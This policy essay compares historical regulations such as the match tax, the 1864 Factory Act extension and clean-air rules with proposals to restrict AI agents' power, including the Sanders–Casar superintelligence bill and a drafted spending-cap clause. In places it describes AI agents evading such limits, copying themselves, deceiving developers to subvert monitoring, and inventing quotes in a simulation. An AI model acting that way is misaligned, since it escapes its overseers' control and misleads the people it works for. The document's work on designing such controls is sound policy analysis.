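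*Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996) credits both the Act and the safe substitute with ending American production of white phosphorus matches. But the Act covered only matches. In 1925 the Bureau of Labor Statistics visited three factories that used white phosphorus in small fireworks and found that 14 workers had developed necrosis, two of whom had died. One manufacturer told the Bureau that it wanted to stop using the ingredient but "felt compelled to continue" until its two competitors stopped too. Unlike the match makers, these firms were still looking for a good substitute, and each expected that if it withdrew its fireworks, another firm would sell them.

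### The Staffordshire potters

In 1863, 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned the British government for a law to restrict child labour in their own trade. Marx quotes the petition in *Capital Volume One*. It deplored the harm to children but said that "any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers" would fail to prevent it. H. A. Bruce, the minister who brought in the bill, told the Commons that this was because only some of the employers would consent (Hansard, *Bill 55 second reading*). The petitioners were a small minority, about one in seven if each firm owned a single factory, as North Staffordshire had 180 pottery factories according to the local history page *Scriven's Report on Child Labour in the pottery industry in 1840*.

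The potteries employed about 11,000 people under 18, including 4,500 between eight and twelve. Children turned the potters' wheels and carried newly moulded ware into drying stoves. Lord Shaftesbury told the House of Lords that a doctor had measured 148°F (64°C) in one of these stoves, according to Hansard. The children worked 11 or 12 hours a day under the best employers and 13 or 14 under the worst. A firm that shortened those hours on its own would have had to hire more children or buy machinery while its neighbours did neither, though nobody calculated the cost.

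The 1864 Act extended the Factory Acts to the potteries and several other trades, including match manufacturing. Children could still start work at eight, but only for half the day, and had to spend part of the rest at school. C. B. Adderley, a Staffordshire member of parliament, called factory law "a protection of the good manufacturer against the bad".

The manufacturers had asked for a law, but they disputed its form. Many wanted the rule that applied in coal mines, which generally barred children under ten, or under twelve if they could not read and write, and let older children work full time. This was stricter about age but much looser about hours. It was also easy to evade, because any "competent schoolmaster" could certify that a boy could read and write, and the law did not define "competent". One school inspector told the government that the education clauses had failed completely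 in the Staffordshire mining districts. A firm's support for having a common rule is therefore weak evidence of which version it will accept.

The potters had also warned that parts of the law would be impossible to obey. Marx, drawing on factory inspectors' reports, writes that these difficulties had vanished within 16 months. The potteries began preparing liquid clay by pressure instead of evaporation, and adopted new stoves that were cooler and burned less fuel. The cost of producing earthenware did not rise. Exports in 1865 were worth £138,628 more than the average of the previous three years.

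The export figure is weak evidence for the law, because the American Civil War ended in 1865 and the United States was a major customer for Staffordshire pottery. The cost figure is better evidence, though it comes from officials who had reason to think well of the law they enforced. But the new equipment required capital, and Marx reports that the Factory Acts hastened the decline of small employers.

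Marx also describes a case in which employers relied on an agreement instead. In 1871 the cotton manufacturers of Blackburn agreed to shorten working hours for a fixed period because the price of raw cotton had risen. The wealthier firms, which both spun and wove, used the reduced output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small firms then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money to help. They had found, as the potters had predicted, that they needed a rule their larger rivals could not avoid.

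### Child labour in the United States

An American state that kept children out of its cotton mills risked losing the mills to a state that did not. The same problem had stopped states from banning phosphorus matches. Moss calls this race to the bottom "degenerative competition".

He also points out an exception, workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay for injuries at work. Forty states passed them between 1911 and 1920 despite fears of losing industry. Injured workers in every state could already sue their employers, so the laws mostly replaced an existing cost. Health and unemployment insurance, which would have added new costs, made little progress in this period. It seems a state could act alone when its law added little to employers' costs.

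For child labour, Congress tried three routes to a national rule.

Congress began in 1916 by banning the shipment across state lines of goods from factories that employed children under 14, or that worked those under 16 for more than eight hours a day. The father of two boys who worked in a North Carolina cotton mill challenged the law, and the Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918). The majority held that Congress could regulate trade between states but not the manufacture of goods. It also rejected the argument about unfair competition, saying that Congress had no general authority to even out economic advantages between states.

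Congress then used a tax, as the match campaign had. From 1919, a factory that employed children in breach of federal standards owed a tenth of its annual profits. The Court struck this down too, in 1922. It considered the charge a penalty rather than a true tax, since a firm that knowingly employed one child for one day owed the same share of its profits as a firm that employed hundreds all year.

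The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 again banned goods made with child labour from interstate trade, and this time the ban lasted. In *United States v. Darby* (1941) the Court unanimously upheld the Act and overruled *Hammer*. It accepted that Congress could stop firms from using interstate trade to compete through substandard working conditions. Getting a secure national rule had taken 25 years, mostly because of disputes over who had the authority to make one.

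The rule's effect is hard to judge. Census takers recorded 18.4% of American children aged 10 to 15 as working in 1910 and 4.7% in 1930, before the 1938 Act. Rising incomes, new machinery, schooling and state laws must account for most of that fall. The Act also exempted much of agriculture, where a large share of the remaining child workers were.

Congress used the tax power more successfully for unemployment insurance. The Social Security Act of 1935 placed a 3% federal tax on payrolls, but forgave 90% of it for employers who paid into a satisfactory state scheme. A state could still refuse to set up a scheme, but refusing no longer saved its employers anything, because they would owe the money to the federal government instead. Every state had a satisfactory scheme within two years, according to Moss.

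### What clean-air rules cost

Economists can measure the effect of American air-quality rules much more precisely, because those rules have been stricter for some factories than for others. Under the Clean Air Act, the federal government decides each year whether each county's air meets the standard for each of several pollutants. Factories that emit a pollutant face tighter rules in counties that fail the standard for it, so researchers can compare them with similar factories in the same industries in counties that pass.

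Greenstone, List and Syverson, in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (2012), compared the two groups' total factor productivity, the amount a factory produces from a given quantity of labour, equipment and materials. A 2011 version of the paper found that productivity was about 2.6% lower in the strictly regulated factories that survived. This figure understates the loss, because counting output in dollars makes factories that raise their prices look more productive than they are, and because the worst-hit factories may close and drop out of the data. After correcting for both problems, Greenstone and colleagues put the loss at 4.8%, or about $21 billion a year, which is 8.8% of manufacturing profits in the period. The effect varied by pollutant, and rules on carbon monoxide appeared to raise productivity, especially at oil refineries.

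Most of this is absolute loss. A factory that needs more labour and equipment to make the same goods would still need them if every county had strict rules. The relative loss depends on how much business moved to the counties with looser rules. Greenstone estimated this in an earlier paper, *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002). Over the first 15 years of the rules, the strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output in polluting industries, compared with the other counties.

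Those figures compare strict counties with lax ones, so they don't measure national job losses. If a firm closes a factory with 500 workers in a strict county and opens the same factory in a lax one, the country loses no jobs, but the gap in jobs between the two groups of counties widens by 1,000. A uniform national rule would have removed the reason for such moves within the United States, though not the reason to move abroad.

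Pollution rules appear to move some production abroad, but only a modest amount. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor studied American trade with Canada and Mexico between 1977 and 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the average industry, the increase in net imports attributed to these costs equaled about a tenth of the total growth in trade.

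Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the literature in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017). They also found that countries that tightened environmental rules ahead of others suffered small but measurable losses of trade, jobs, plants and productivity, at least in the short run, and mostly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These effects were small compared with other influences on where firms produce, such as transport costs, skilled workers and closeness to customers.

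This finding does not transfer easily to AI. A steelworks is expensive to move and its products are heavy, so it can bear some extra cost before losing customers to foreign suppliers. A customer of an online AI agent may be able to switch to a foreign competitor in an afternoon. Pollution control is also a small part of most factories' costs, whereas a limit on an AI system's power can change what the product is able to do.

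### The Porter hypothesis

The business scholar Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules could make firms more competitive, and he developed the case with Claas van der Linde in 1995. Pollution is often wasted material or energy, so a firm that has to cut it may look closely at its production for the first time and find savings it had overlooked. The potters' new stoves fit the argument well, since they saved fuel and were also easier on the children who carried ware into them.

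Economists distinguish the weak claim that strict rules lead firms to innovate from the strong claim that the innovations save more than the rules cost. Dechezleprêtre and Sato found good support for the weak claim, since environmental rules lead firms to develop cleaner technology, but they did not find that the benefits to regulated firms were generally large enough to cover the costs. The 4.8% productivity loss also counts against the strong claim. The carbon monoxide result and the Staffordshire pottery industry are possible exceptions, but an average can have exceptions in either direction.

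The rules may still have been worthwhile, because productivity statistics count the steel a factory makes but not the asthma its neighbours avoid. The evidence only weakens the hope that a good rule will pay for itself within the firms it binds. A designer of a power restriction should expect developers to find cheaper ways to comply than they predict, as the potters did, but should still allow for some absolute loss.

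### Which conditions mattered

Four conditions seem to have helped these rules work. Outsiders could detect breaches, firms had a substitute for what they gave up, there were few producers to watch, and the authority that made the rule could keep non-compliant goods out of the market.

| Case | Detecting a breach | Substitute | Producers | Control of the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US matches, 1912 | Test the match | Yes, under 5% dearer | 16 factories | Tax at home, bans on imports and exports |
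| US fireworks, 1925 | Test the firework | Not yet | 3 factories | No rule |
| Staffordshire potteries, 1864 | Inspect the workshop | Machinery, older workers | 180 factories | British factories only |
| US child labour, 1916–1941 | Inspect the workplace | Machinery, older workers | Many thousands | In doubt until 1941 |
| US clean-air rules | Measure the pollution | Partial | Tens of thousands | Stricter in some counties than others |

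Having few producers seems to matter least. Three fireworks firms could not stop on their own, while 180 pottery factories adapted to a law within two years. A small number makes inspection cheaper but also risks monopoly, as the dispute over Diamond's patent showed.

If inspectors can detect a breach and the authority controls the market, the rule binds every competitor in practice and removes the relative loss. A good substitute reduces the absolute loss. The match law met all of these conditions, which makes it an unusually favourable precedent.

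Power restrictions on AI compare worst with the earlier rules in the availability of substitutes. Match makers could give up the poison because the safe match struck just as well. For an AI agent, nothing harmless does the same job as money, computing capacity or copies of itself. Child labour in the potteries is a closer comparison, because the cheap labour was itself the advantage, and the potters replaced it partly with machines. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a person who approves its requests quickly, or a set of permissions fitted closely to one task. Experiments with specialised agents, which lost no usefulness under fixed rules, suggest that this works when the task is narrow. It does not work for a general-purpose agent whose owner bought it to avoid having to answer questions.

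Breaking a rule on AI agents would also be more profitable. A match maker who secretly used white phosphorus would have saved less than 5%, and would have saved no more the next year. A developer that secretly let its agents reinvest their profits could gain an advantage that grew every month. Congress could set a tax at forty times the gain from using white phosphorus because it knew roughly how large that gain was. Nobody yet has such an estimate for AI agents, so a fixed fine might be far too low.

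A rule for companies that train frontier models would cover only a few producers, as the match law did. A rule for everyone who runs an agent would cover far more, because a great many businesses can take an existing model and give it a bank account. The 1864 Act met a similar difficulty in fustian cutting, a textile trade in which about 600 of the 1,560 young workers were employed in private houses. Bruce admitted that the law would be hard to enforce there, though he thought it possible. Inspectors enforcing the broader AI rule would face the same problem on a much larger scale. If one developer owns the best method of enforcing the restriction, the others will also need access to it on fair terms, or the rule will give that developer the kind of advantage the match tax could have given Diamond.

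Control of the market depends on detecting breaches. A customs officer could send a foreign match to a chemist, and the match would not change afterwards, but an AI service can receive wider permissions the day after it passes an inspection, without any visible change to the product. The history of phossy jaw also suggests that inspectors should not wait for signs of harm. Factory visits found 16 victims, while visits to a few workers' homes found 82, and the phosphorus was much easier to find than the disease. For an AI agent, the closest equivalents to phosphorus are things that leave a record with someone other than its developer, such as a bank account or a contract for rented computers. A restriction that refers to these will be much easier to enforce than one that refers to power in general.

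## Writing a power restriction that can be applied to every developer

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement in Beijing listing red lines for AI systems. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. One red line is that no AI system should take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence". This expresses the aim of a power restriction well, but an inspector could not apply it, because whether an action breaks the rule depends almost entirely on what counts as "unduly".

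Suppose the shop agent has a good month. It spends the revenue on advertising, opens accounts with two more marketplaces and adds 4,000 names to the customer list. This increase in power is modest compared with what an ambitious human manager might do, but large compared with what the agent needed to keep the shelves full. The statement does not specify which comparison matters, whether the owner's permission makes an increase acceptable, or whether thirty small increases count as one large one. It is also unclear whose power grew, since the accounts and the customer list belong to the shop.

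Legislators sometimes use vague words like "unduly" and leave courts to define them. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition law, bans every restraint of trade, which taken literally would cover many ordinary contracts. In 1911 the Supreme Court read it as banning only unreasonable restraints, and later decisions established that some practices, such as price-fixing among competitors, are always unlawful. Until courts had similarly clarified "unduly", cautious developers would read it strictly and lose customers to bolder ones who read it loosely. A vague common rule can therefore leave much of the competitive penalty in place.

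The Beijing statement also includes a clearer red line: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. People could still dispute what counts as approval, but they would know to look for a record of it.

### Four things a rule can restrict

An AI agent might be able to rent a server, actually rent one, hold the lease in its own name, or have its owner's permission to rent one. These are separate things, and a rule can forbid any of them.

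| What the rule restricts | Example | What an inspector checks | Useful products it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | No system that can copy itself to another computer | Test results for the model | Coding and security tools with the same skills |
| Conduct | No system may open an account without approval | Activity logs, compared with records at banks and hosting companies | Few if the rule names specific acts, many if it bans "undue" growth |
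| Legal standing | No system may own property or direct a company | Company registers, land titles, names on accounts | Almost none at present |
| The operator's authority | No business may let its agent rent servers unsupervised | Permission settings, payment limits, contracts | Agents that people buy to avoid supervising them |

Restrictions on capability apply earliest, since an evaluator can test a model before anyone sells it. They also interfere most with useful products, because a skill that would be dangerous in one product may be essential to another. Restrictions on conduct interfere least, but they take effect only once the agent has acted. Restrictions on the authority an operator gives an agent apply between these two stages, because a business breaks them by giving the agent too much access, even if the agent never uses it.

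Operators, who are usually the developers' customers, far outnumber developers. But a common rule can require developers to build the limit into the product, so that inspectors need to visit only the developers. This works less well if customers can download a model and build an agent around it themselves.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most ambitious American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), mainly restricts capability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written rules for it.

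Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill counts a system as superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written before they introduced the bill, was broader. It covered systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

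An inspector applying the definition based on performance would need a list of tasks and a group of people for comparison. A model might beat the average adult at most written tasks but lose to specialists at many of them, and its score would fall if the list included physical tasks such as repairing a boiler. Disempowerment is even harder to assess because nobody can safely test for it, so an evaluator would have to infer it from skills such as hacking, persuasion and long-term planning. The result would also depend on access, since a model on an isolated computer can do much less than the same model with an internet connection and a budget.

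The bill's list of precursor traits would probably matter sooner. Del Schlangen quotes it in the libertarian magazine Reason, in a November 2026 article arguing that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, including deploying it inside the developer's own company.

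Two of the six traits appear in Schlangen's article, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports three more. The last item below is probably the sixth, since the sponsors named it among the abilities they wanted to ban. Each trait, at least when read broadly, also appears in products that people find useful.

- The capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Coding agents that write and run experiments may have it.
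- The ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Security companies use such tools to find weaknesses in their clients' networks.
- The capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A model that helps to design vaccines may know much of the same biology.
- The capacity to deceive humans. A poker program does this, and so does an agent that bluffs about its budget when it haggles with a supplier.
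- The capacity to modify its own functions. An assistant that writes itself a new tool for a repetitive job could count.
- The ability to subvert shutdown commands. Ordinary software often restarts automatically after a crash, so a drafter would have to separate that from resisting a person who wants it off.

The pause has a much sharper boundary. It applies to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, or individual computer calculations. An inspector could check this from records of how many chips were used and for how long. For example, a cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed on average, performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second in total. It would reach the threshold in about 29 days. An earlier testing bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025), set its threshold ten times higher, which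 the same cluster would take more than nine months to reach. The bill also let a cabinet secretary propose a new definition as technology changed.

A computation threshold treats every developer alike, but it measures the computation used in training rather than what the system may acquire. The pause would cover a large translation model with no access to money or accounts, but not a smaller model that runs a business and rents its own servers. One of the precursor traits might still make the smaller model illegal.

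The pause would begin immediately and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Congress could therefore prolong the pause indefinitely by declining to fund the department. After the pause, Stan reports, developers would need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

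People who violated the Act could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. Such penalties would outweigh almost any commercial gain from cheating, if the authorities could detect it. But Schlangen points out that criminal liability covers reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness generally means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. An engineer who suspected that a new model might have one of the six traits could be prosecuted for training it.

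### Would the bill outlaw systems already in use?

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would apply to models that already exist. When they announced the bill, its sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. By their description, frontier models already have two of the traits the bill forbids.

Evidence from AI companies partly supports this. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes agents that write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still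 set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Whether this counts as a capacity to "automate" the process of AI research depends on whether a system must be able to do all of the work or only some of it. The 26% falls well short of all of it, but if some is enough, the trait would arguably have covered programming assistants years ago. Systems might also qualify by "greatly" accelerating research, but that word is about as vague as "unduly". Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. That bill would still have to define the term, which S. 5493 uses once without defining.

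A more measurable version might resemble the threshold for AI-driven progress in Anthropic's own policy, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects improvement in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra judged from an outside evaluation that Anthropic had already crossed it. A law that borrowed this threshold would still need an agreed measure of overall capability. It would also have to specify whose earlier rate counted, since a slow developer could double its own rate and remain behind everyone else.

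The sponsors want to act because of what AI systems can already do. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, points to incidents in 2026 in which AI systems escaped their developers' control. It also argues that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have taken no meaningful steps to honour their stated commitments to stop or delay work on models that outran their safeguards. Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes supporting statements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and from an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity.

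Schlangen and the sponsors largely agree about what today's models can do but disagree about whether that is a reason to ban them. The bill also seems to conflict with the sponsors' plans. Casar said it would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, and the bill provides charters for advanced AI once the pause ends. But if every frontier model has at least one precursor trait, none could lawfully receive a charter. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might make a model legal again. However, it would be difficult to remove a model's ability to hack without damaging its ability to program, because finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it.

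Schlangen's other objection, that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, is weaker. The match law applied whether or not a particular box of matches had made anyone ill. A lawyer's essay, *Why outcome-based AGI bans’ proposals don’t work*, argues that a ban on very powerful AI has to apply before the harm, and should therefore name precursor capabilities as precisely as nuclear treaties name fissile material. Otherwise, the essay warns, companies' lawyers will find the grey areas and advise their clients how to get around the ban.

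By that standard, S. 5493 has the right structure, but its terms are too vague. A chemist can test whether a match contains white phosphorus, but there is no comparable test for "the capacity to deceive humans." As written, that phrase would cover the model that invented competitors' quotes in the vending-machine simulation. A usable version would specify the test, including what tools the model gets, how many attempts it has and what score counts as a failure. Developers might then train models to score just below the limit, so evaluators would have to keep some of the tests secret and replace them often.

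The bill faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti notes.

### The British bill

Two weeks before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a similar ban in the British Parliament with his Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the British bill with the help of a parliamentary lawyer. Perrigo (2026) reported on both efforts for TIME in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

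The British definition, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, covers AI that can seriously damage national security through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", regardless of how intelligent the system is. A model that beat every scientist at chemistry would therefore be legal if it could not get around the authorities, while a much less intelligent system that could disable the police computer network might be banned.

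This is closer to a power restriction than a comparison with human performance is, and it allows more useful products. But an inspector would still have to predict the result of a contest between a system and the state, which would depend partly on how well the state protected its computers. A model could become illegal because a government department had failed to update its software. "Circumvent" is also a broad word, though the requirement of serious damage to national security should exclude an agent that helps someone avoid a minor penalty.

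Sobel had earlier proposed an amendment to another bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. Its definition of superintelligence, quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, covered systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have to be able to do all three, so one that had already escaped oversight might fall outside the definition if it could not also upend international stability.

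When Sobel introduced the bill in Parliament, he described superintelligence more concretely, as something that can improve itself, replicate itself and resist shutdown. An evaluator could test for each of these abilities. The bill would also monitor and restrict precursors to superintelligence, and people who broke the ban could face large fines or prison. The bill has little chance of becoming law, since private members' bills rarely pass without the government's support.

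### Rules about conduct

A rule about conduct does not require predicting what a system might do. California's law on frontier models uses examples of conduct to define incidents, though it does not ban the systems involved. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, a critical safety incident occurs if a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

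This clause is much narrower than "the capacity to deceive humans". It excludes the poker program and the agent that bluffs about its budget, because neither is trying to escape supervision. Every developer could understand roughly what the clause covers, though "materially" would still need interpretation.

The drawback is that someone has to notice the deception, and the better a model is at subverting monitoring, the less evidence it may leave. Conduct rules are safer to rely on for acts that leave a record with someone else, such as opening a bank account.

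A conduct rule must also bind a person or a company, because an AI system cannot pay a fine. The rule "No AI system shall open an account" in effect requires developers to prevent their systems from opening accounts. It should specify whether a developer is at fault for every breach or only for those that reasonable precautions would have stopped.

### Personhood, property and company office

A legal person can own property, make contracts and sue. People and companies are legal persons, but several American states have passed laws denying that status to AI systems. Idaho passed a statute in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that stops government bodies from granting or recognising personhood for a similar list. Both laws are in force. Their lists suggest that legislators were thinking of campaigns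 for the rights of rivers and animals at least as much as AI.

Ohio House Bill 469 would go further. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them personhood, and bar them from marrying, owning property (including financial accounts and intellectual property), or serving as a company's officer, director or manager. Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced the bill in September 2025, and the House sent it to its technology committee. It will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the session ends on December 31, 2026.

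Compliance with these rules is easy to check and costs developers almost nothing. The shop agent never needed to own its stock, because it can buy and sell in the owner's name. Developers who comply therefore face hardly any competitive penalty, which helps explain why states have been willing to act alone, as they were with workers' compensation a century ago.

Rules against AI agents owning assets also do little to limit the agents' power, because an agent that cannot own a bank account can still control one if its owner hands over the password. The rules do preserve a person's legal right to take the money back, and they keep someone accountable for how the agent spent it. Both are worth having, especially if people later want to leave money to an AI system or set one up as a business with no owner.

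Restrictions on who can hold office in a company are easier to avoid. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, already requires a corporation's directors to be human. But the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a limited liability company could give software something close to legal personhood. A founder sets up the company, signs an operating agreement that commits it to follow the software's decisions, and then withdraws, leaving a company that can own property and has no human members. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this, and many state laws dissolve a company that goes too long without members. Ohio's ban on AI managers might prevent this arrangement in companies formed there, but a founder could register the company in another state. The ban also wouldn't stop a human director from approving whatever the software recommends, because the company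 register would look normal.

### A clause for the shop agent

Restricting what an operator may authorise is the most promising way to limit the power of an agent like the one that runs the online shop. A clause could read as follows, with illustrative figures.

1. The agent may not commit more than $20,000 in any 30 days. A commitment counts on the day the agent makes it, even if payment is due later. The owner may lower this cap, or raise it for up to 90 days at a time by a signed decision.
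2. The owner, or an employee with the owner's authority, must approve before the agent opens an account, rents computing capacity, buys any part of a business, or accepts an obligation lasting more than 90 days. One approval may cover several such acts if it states a maximum cost and expires within 14 days.
3. The agent may not start a copy of itself, or start any other AI agent that can use the shop's accounts. No approval lifts this ban. The owner or the developer may start further agents, but all of them share one spending cap.
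4. A developer may not supply an agent that can spend a business's money unless controls outside the agent enforce these limits and keep records for two years. Anyone who connects a downloaded model to a business's accounts counts as its developer.

The clause does not refer to intelligence or power, and it applies equally to large and small developers. The technology for the spending cap already exists, since many banks let companies limit what an employee can spend on a company card. The copying ban also covers other agents, because an agent could otherwise pass its work to a slightly different model. The ban does not apply to helpers that only read documents or draft replies, which many products use.

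### Three cases

Ordinary restocking rarely involves the owner. Suppose the agent has committed $9,000 in the past 30 days and orders $6,000 of mugs from a wholesaler with which the shop already has an account. The total is now $15,000, which is under the cap, so the order goes through. If the mugs sell out in two days, another $7,000 order would bring the total to $22,000, so the agent has to ask the owner first. The cap therefore slows the shop most in unusually good months, when it would otherwise grow fastest. A common rule imposes the same delay on the shop's competitors.

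Renting extra servers during a sales peak is harder. The owner expects a busy holiday weekend, so on Thursday she approves up to $500 of extra computing capacity for the next week. The agent can rent servers for the shop's website whenever traffic rises, without asking her again. It still cannot start copies of itself to answer customers, but she can ask the developer to start nine more agents, and all ten will share the $20,000 cap. If she has done neither and is asleep when the customers arrive, they will have to wait.

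Many hosting companies add capacity automatically when traffic rises, and a drafter would have to decide whether this counts as the agent renting capacity. There is little reason to object if the extra capacity serves only the website, but if it also lets the agent run faster or hold more conversations at once, the agent gains computing capacity without asking. A sensible rule would exempt automatic increases for the website and set a fixed limit on the agent's own capacity.

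Buying a supplier shows why a spending cap is not enough. Suppose a small candle maker is for sale at $12,000, and the agent has committed only $5,000 that month. The purchase would fit under the cap, but it would give the agent control of a business with its own bank account, staff and customers, some of whom may be the shop's competitors. The approval rule applies whatever the price. If the owner agrees, the candle maker belongs to her, and the agent needs further approval before opening any new accounts for the business. The clause would need another sentence to cover the candle maker's existing accounts.

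The agent could get some of the same influence without buying anything. A contract for the candle maker's entire output would need approval if it lasted more than 90 days, but the agent could sign an 80-day contract and keep renewing it. The drafter could count renewals as a single obligation, but someone would soon find another arrangement that the list leaves out. An owner who receives forty approval requests a day may also start to grant them without reading them, so the developer's records should include how long each decision took.

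The clause limits only the power that somebody grants to an agent. If the agent steals a password or persuades a stranger to open an account for it, an inspector who checks the permission settings will find nothing wrong. Regulators would still need capability tests for hacking and deception, at least for frontier models.

A cap on each shop also doesn't limit the total power of one model. If 10,000 shops use agents built on the same model, those agents can together commit up to $200 million a month without any of them exceeding the cap. If they all reacted the same way to the same news, they could buy up most of the country's candles, even without communicating. To prevent this, the rule would need a separate limit on the combined spending of all agents running on one developer's model, and only the developer or the payment companies could see enough of the market to enforce it.

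## Imposing the restriction by statute or licence

The clause for the shop agent binds nobody until some authority adopts it. A legislature can do so in three main ways. It can require developers to get approval before releasing a model, impose duties on them that last as long as the model is in use, or let officials block a model that looks dangerous. Each of these removes a different part of the competitive penalty.

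### Approval, continuing duties and the power to block

Suppose two developers finish training similar models on the same day and, as in Bores's example, Company A wants to test for six months and Company B for three. If both need approval and the regulator's own tests take six months, both launch in month six, and Company B gains nothing by testing less. Neither of the other methods equalises launch dates in this way.

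Approval equalises timing only if the regulator has enough staff. If it reviews one model at a time and each review takes two months, three developers that apply together will launch after two, four and six months. New models gain most of their users within weeks, so the last developer in the queue could lose more from the wait than from the restriction. A regulator could avoid this by reviewing models in parallel, or by having all models approved in a quarter launch on the same date.

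Mandatory vetting seems likely to create a queue in the United States. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs the current voluntary tests, has a budget of $15 million. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for mandatory vetting, partly because developers can withdraw from the voluntary tests at any time.

An approval requirement can also reward careful developers. If a review ends as soon as the model passes, a developer that submits thorough evidence at the start gets to market sooner than one that has to do more tests.

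Approval is less useful for power restrictions, because an agent's permissions can change afterwards. A limit such as the shop agent's spending cap has to apply every day, so it needs a continuing duty. This duty removes the competitive disadvantage of having a less useful product, since every agent has the same cap. It does not equalise launch dates, so Company B can still release in month three if its agent has the cap. Unequal launch dates matter more for tests of dangerous skills, such as hacking, than for a cap that developers can build in fairly quickly.

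A power to block models applies to one developer at a time. Suppose Company B launches three months early, and there is a 10% chance that officials then block its model for 90 days. It gains three months of sales and has an expected loss of about nine days of sales. Even a certain 90-day block would only cancel the head start. The threat is stronger if officials can renew the block or if customers lose trust in the company, but the power is better suited to emergencies than to discouraging developers from racing.

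Blocking particular models can also distort competition. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, while developers that received no such order or request could keep selling. *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls these interventions a de facto licensing scheme.

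### The state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the main American laws on frontier models. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares them with one another and with the European rules. SB 53 and RAISE cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations by developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. According to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026), all three laws share the same scope, definitions and core obligations.

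A covered developer must publish a safety framework that sets out which severe risks it looks for and how it reduces them. It must also assess its models for those risks and report serious incidents. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours. California and Illinois usually allow 15 days, but only 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Illinois also requires an independent audit, which no other state does. Earlier versions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE included outside evaluation, but legislators removed it, in New York after fierce opposition. Developers in those two states therefore only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

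None of the three laws gives officials a specific power to block a model. California's legislature had passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and no later state bill that CSIS examined revived the idea.

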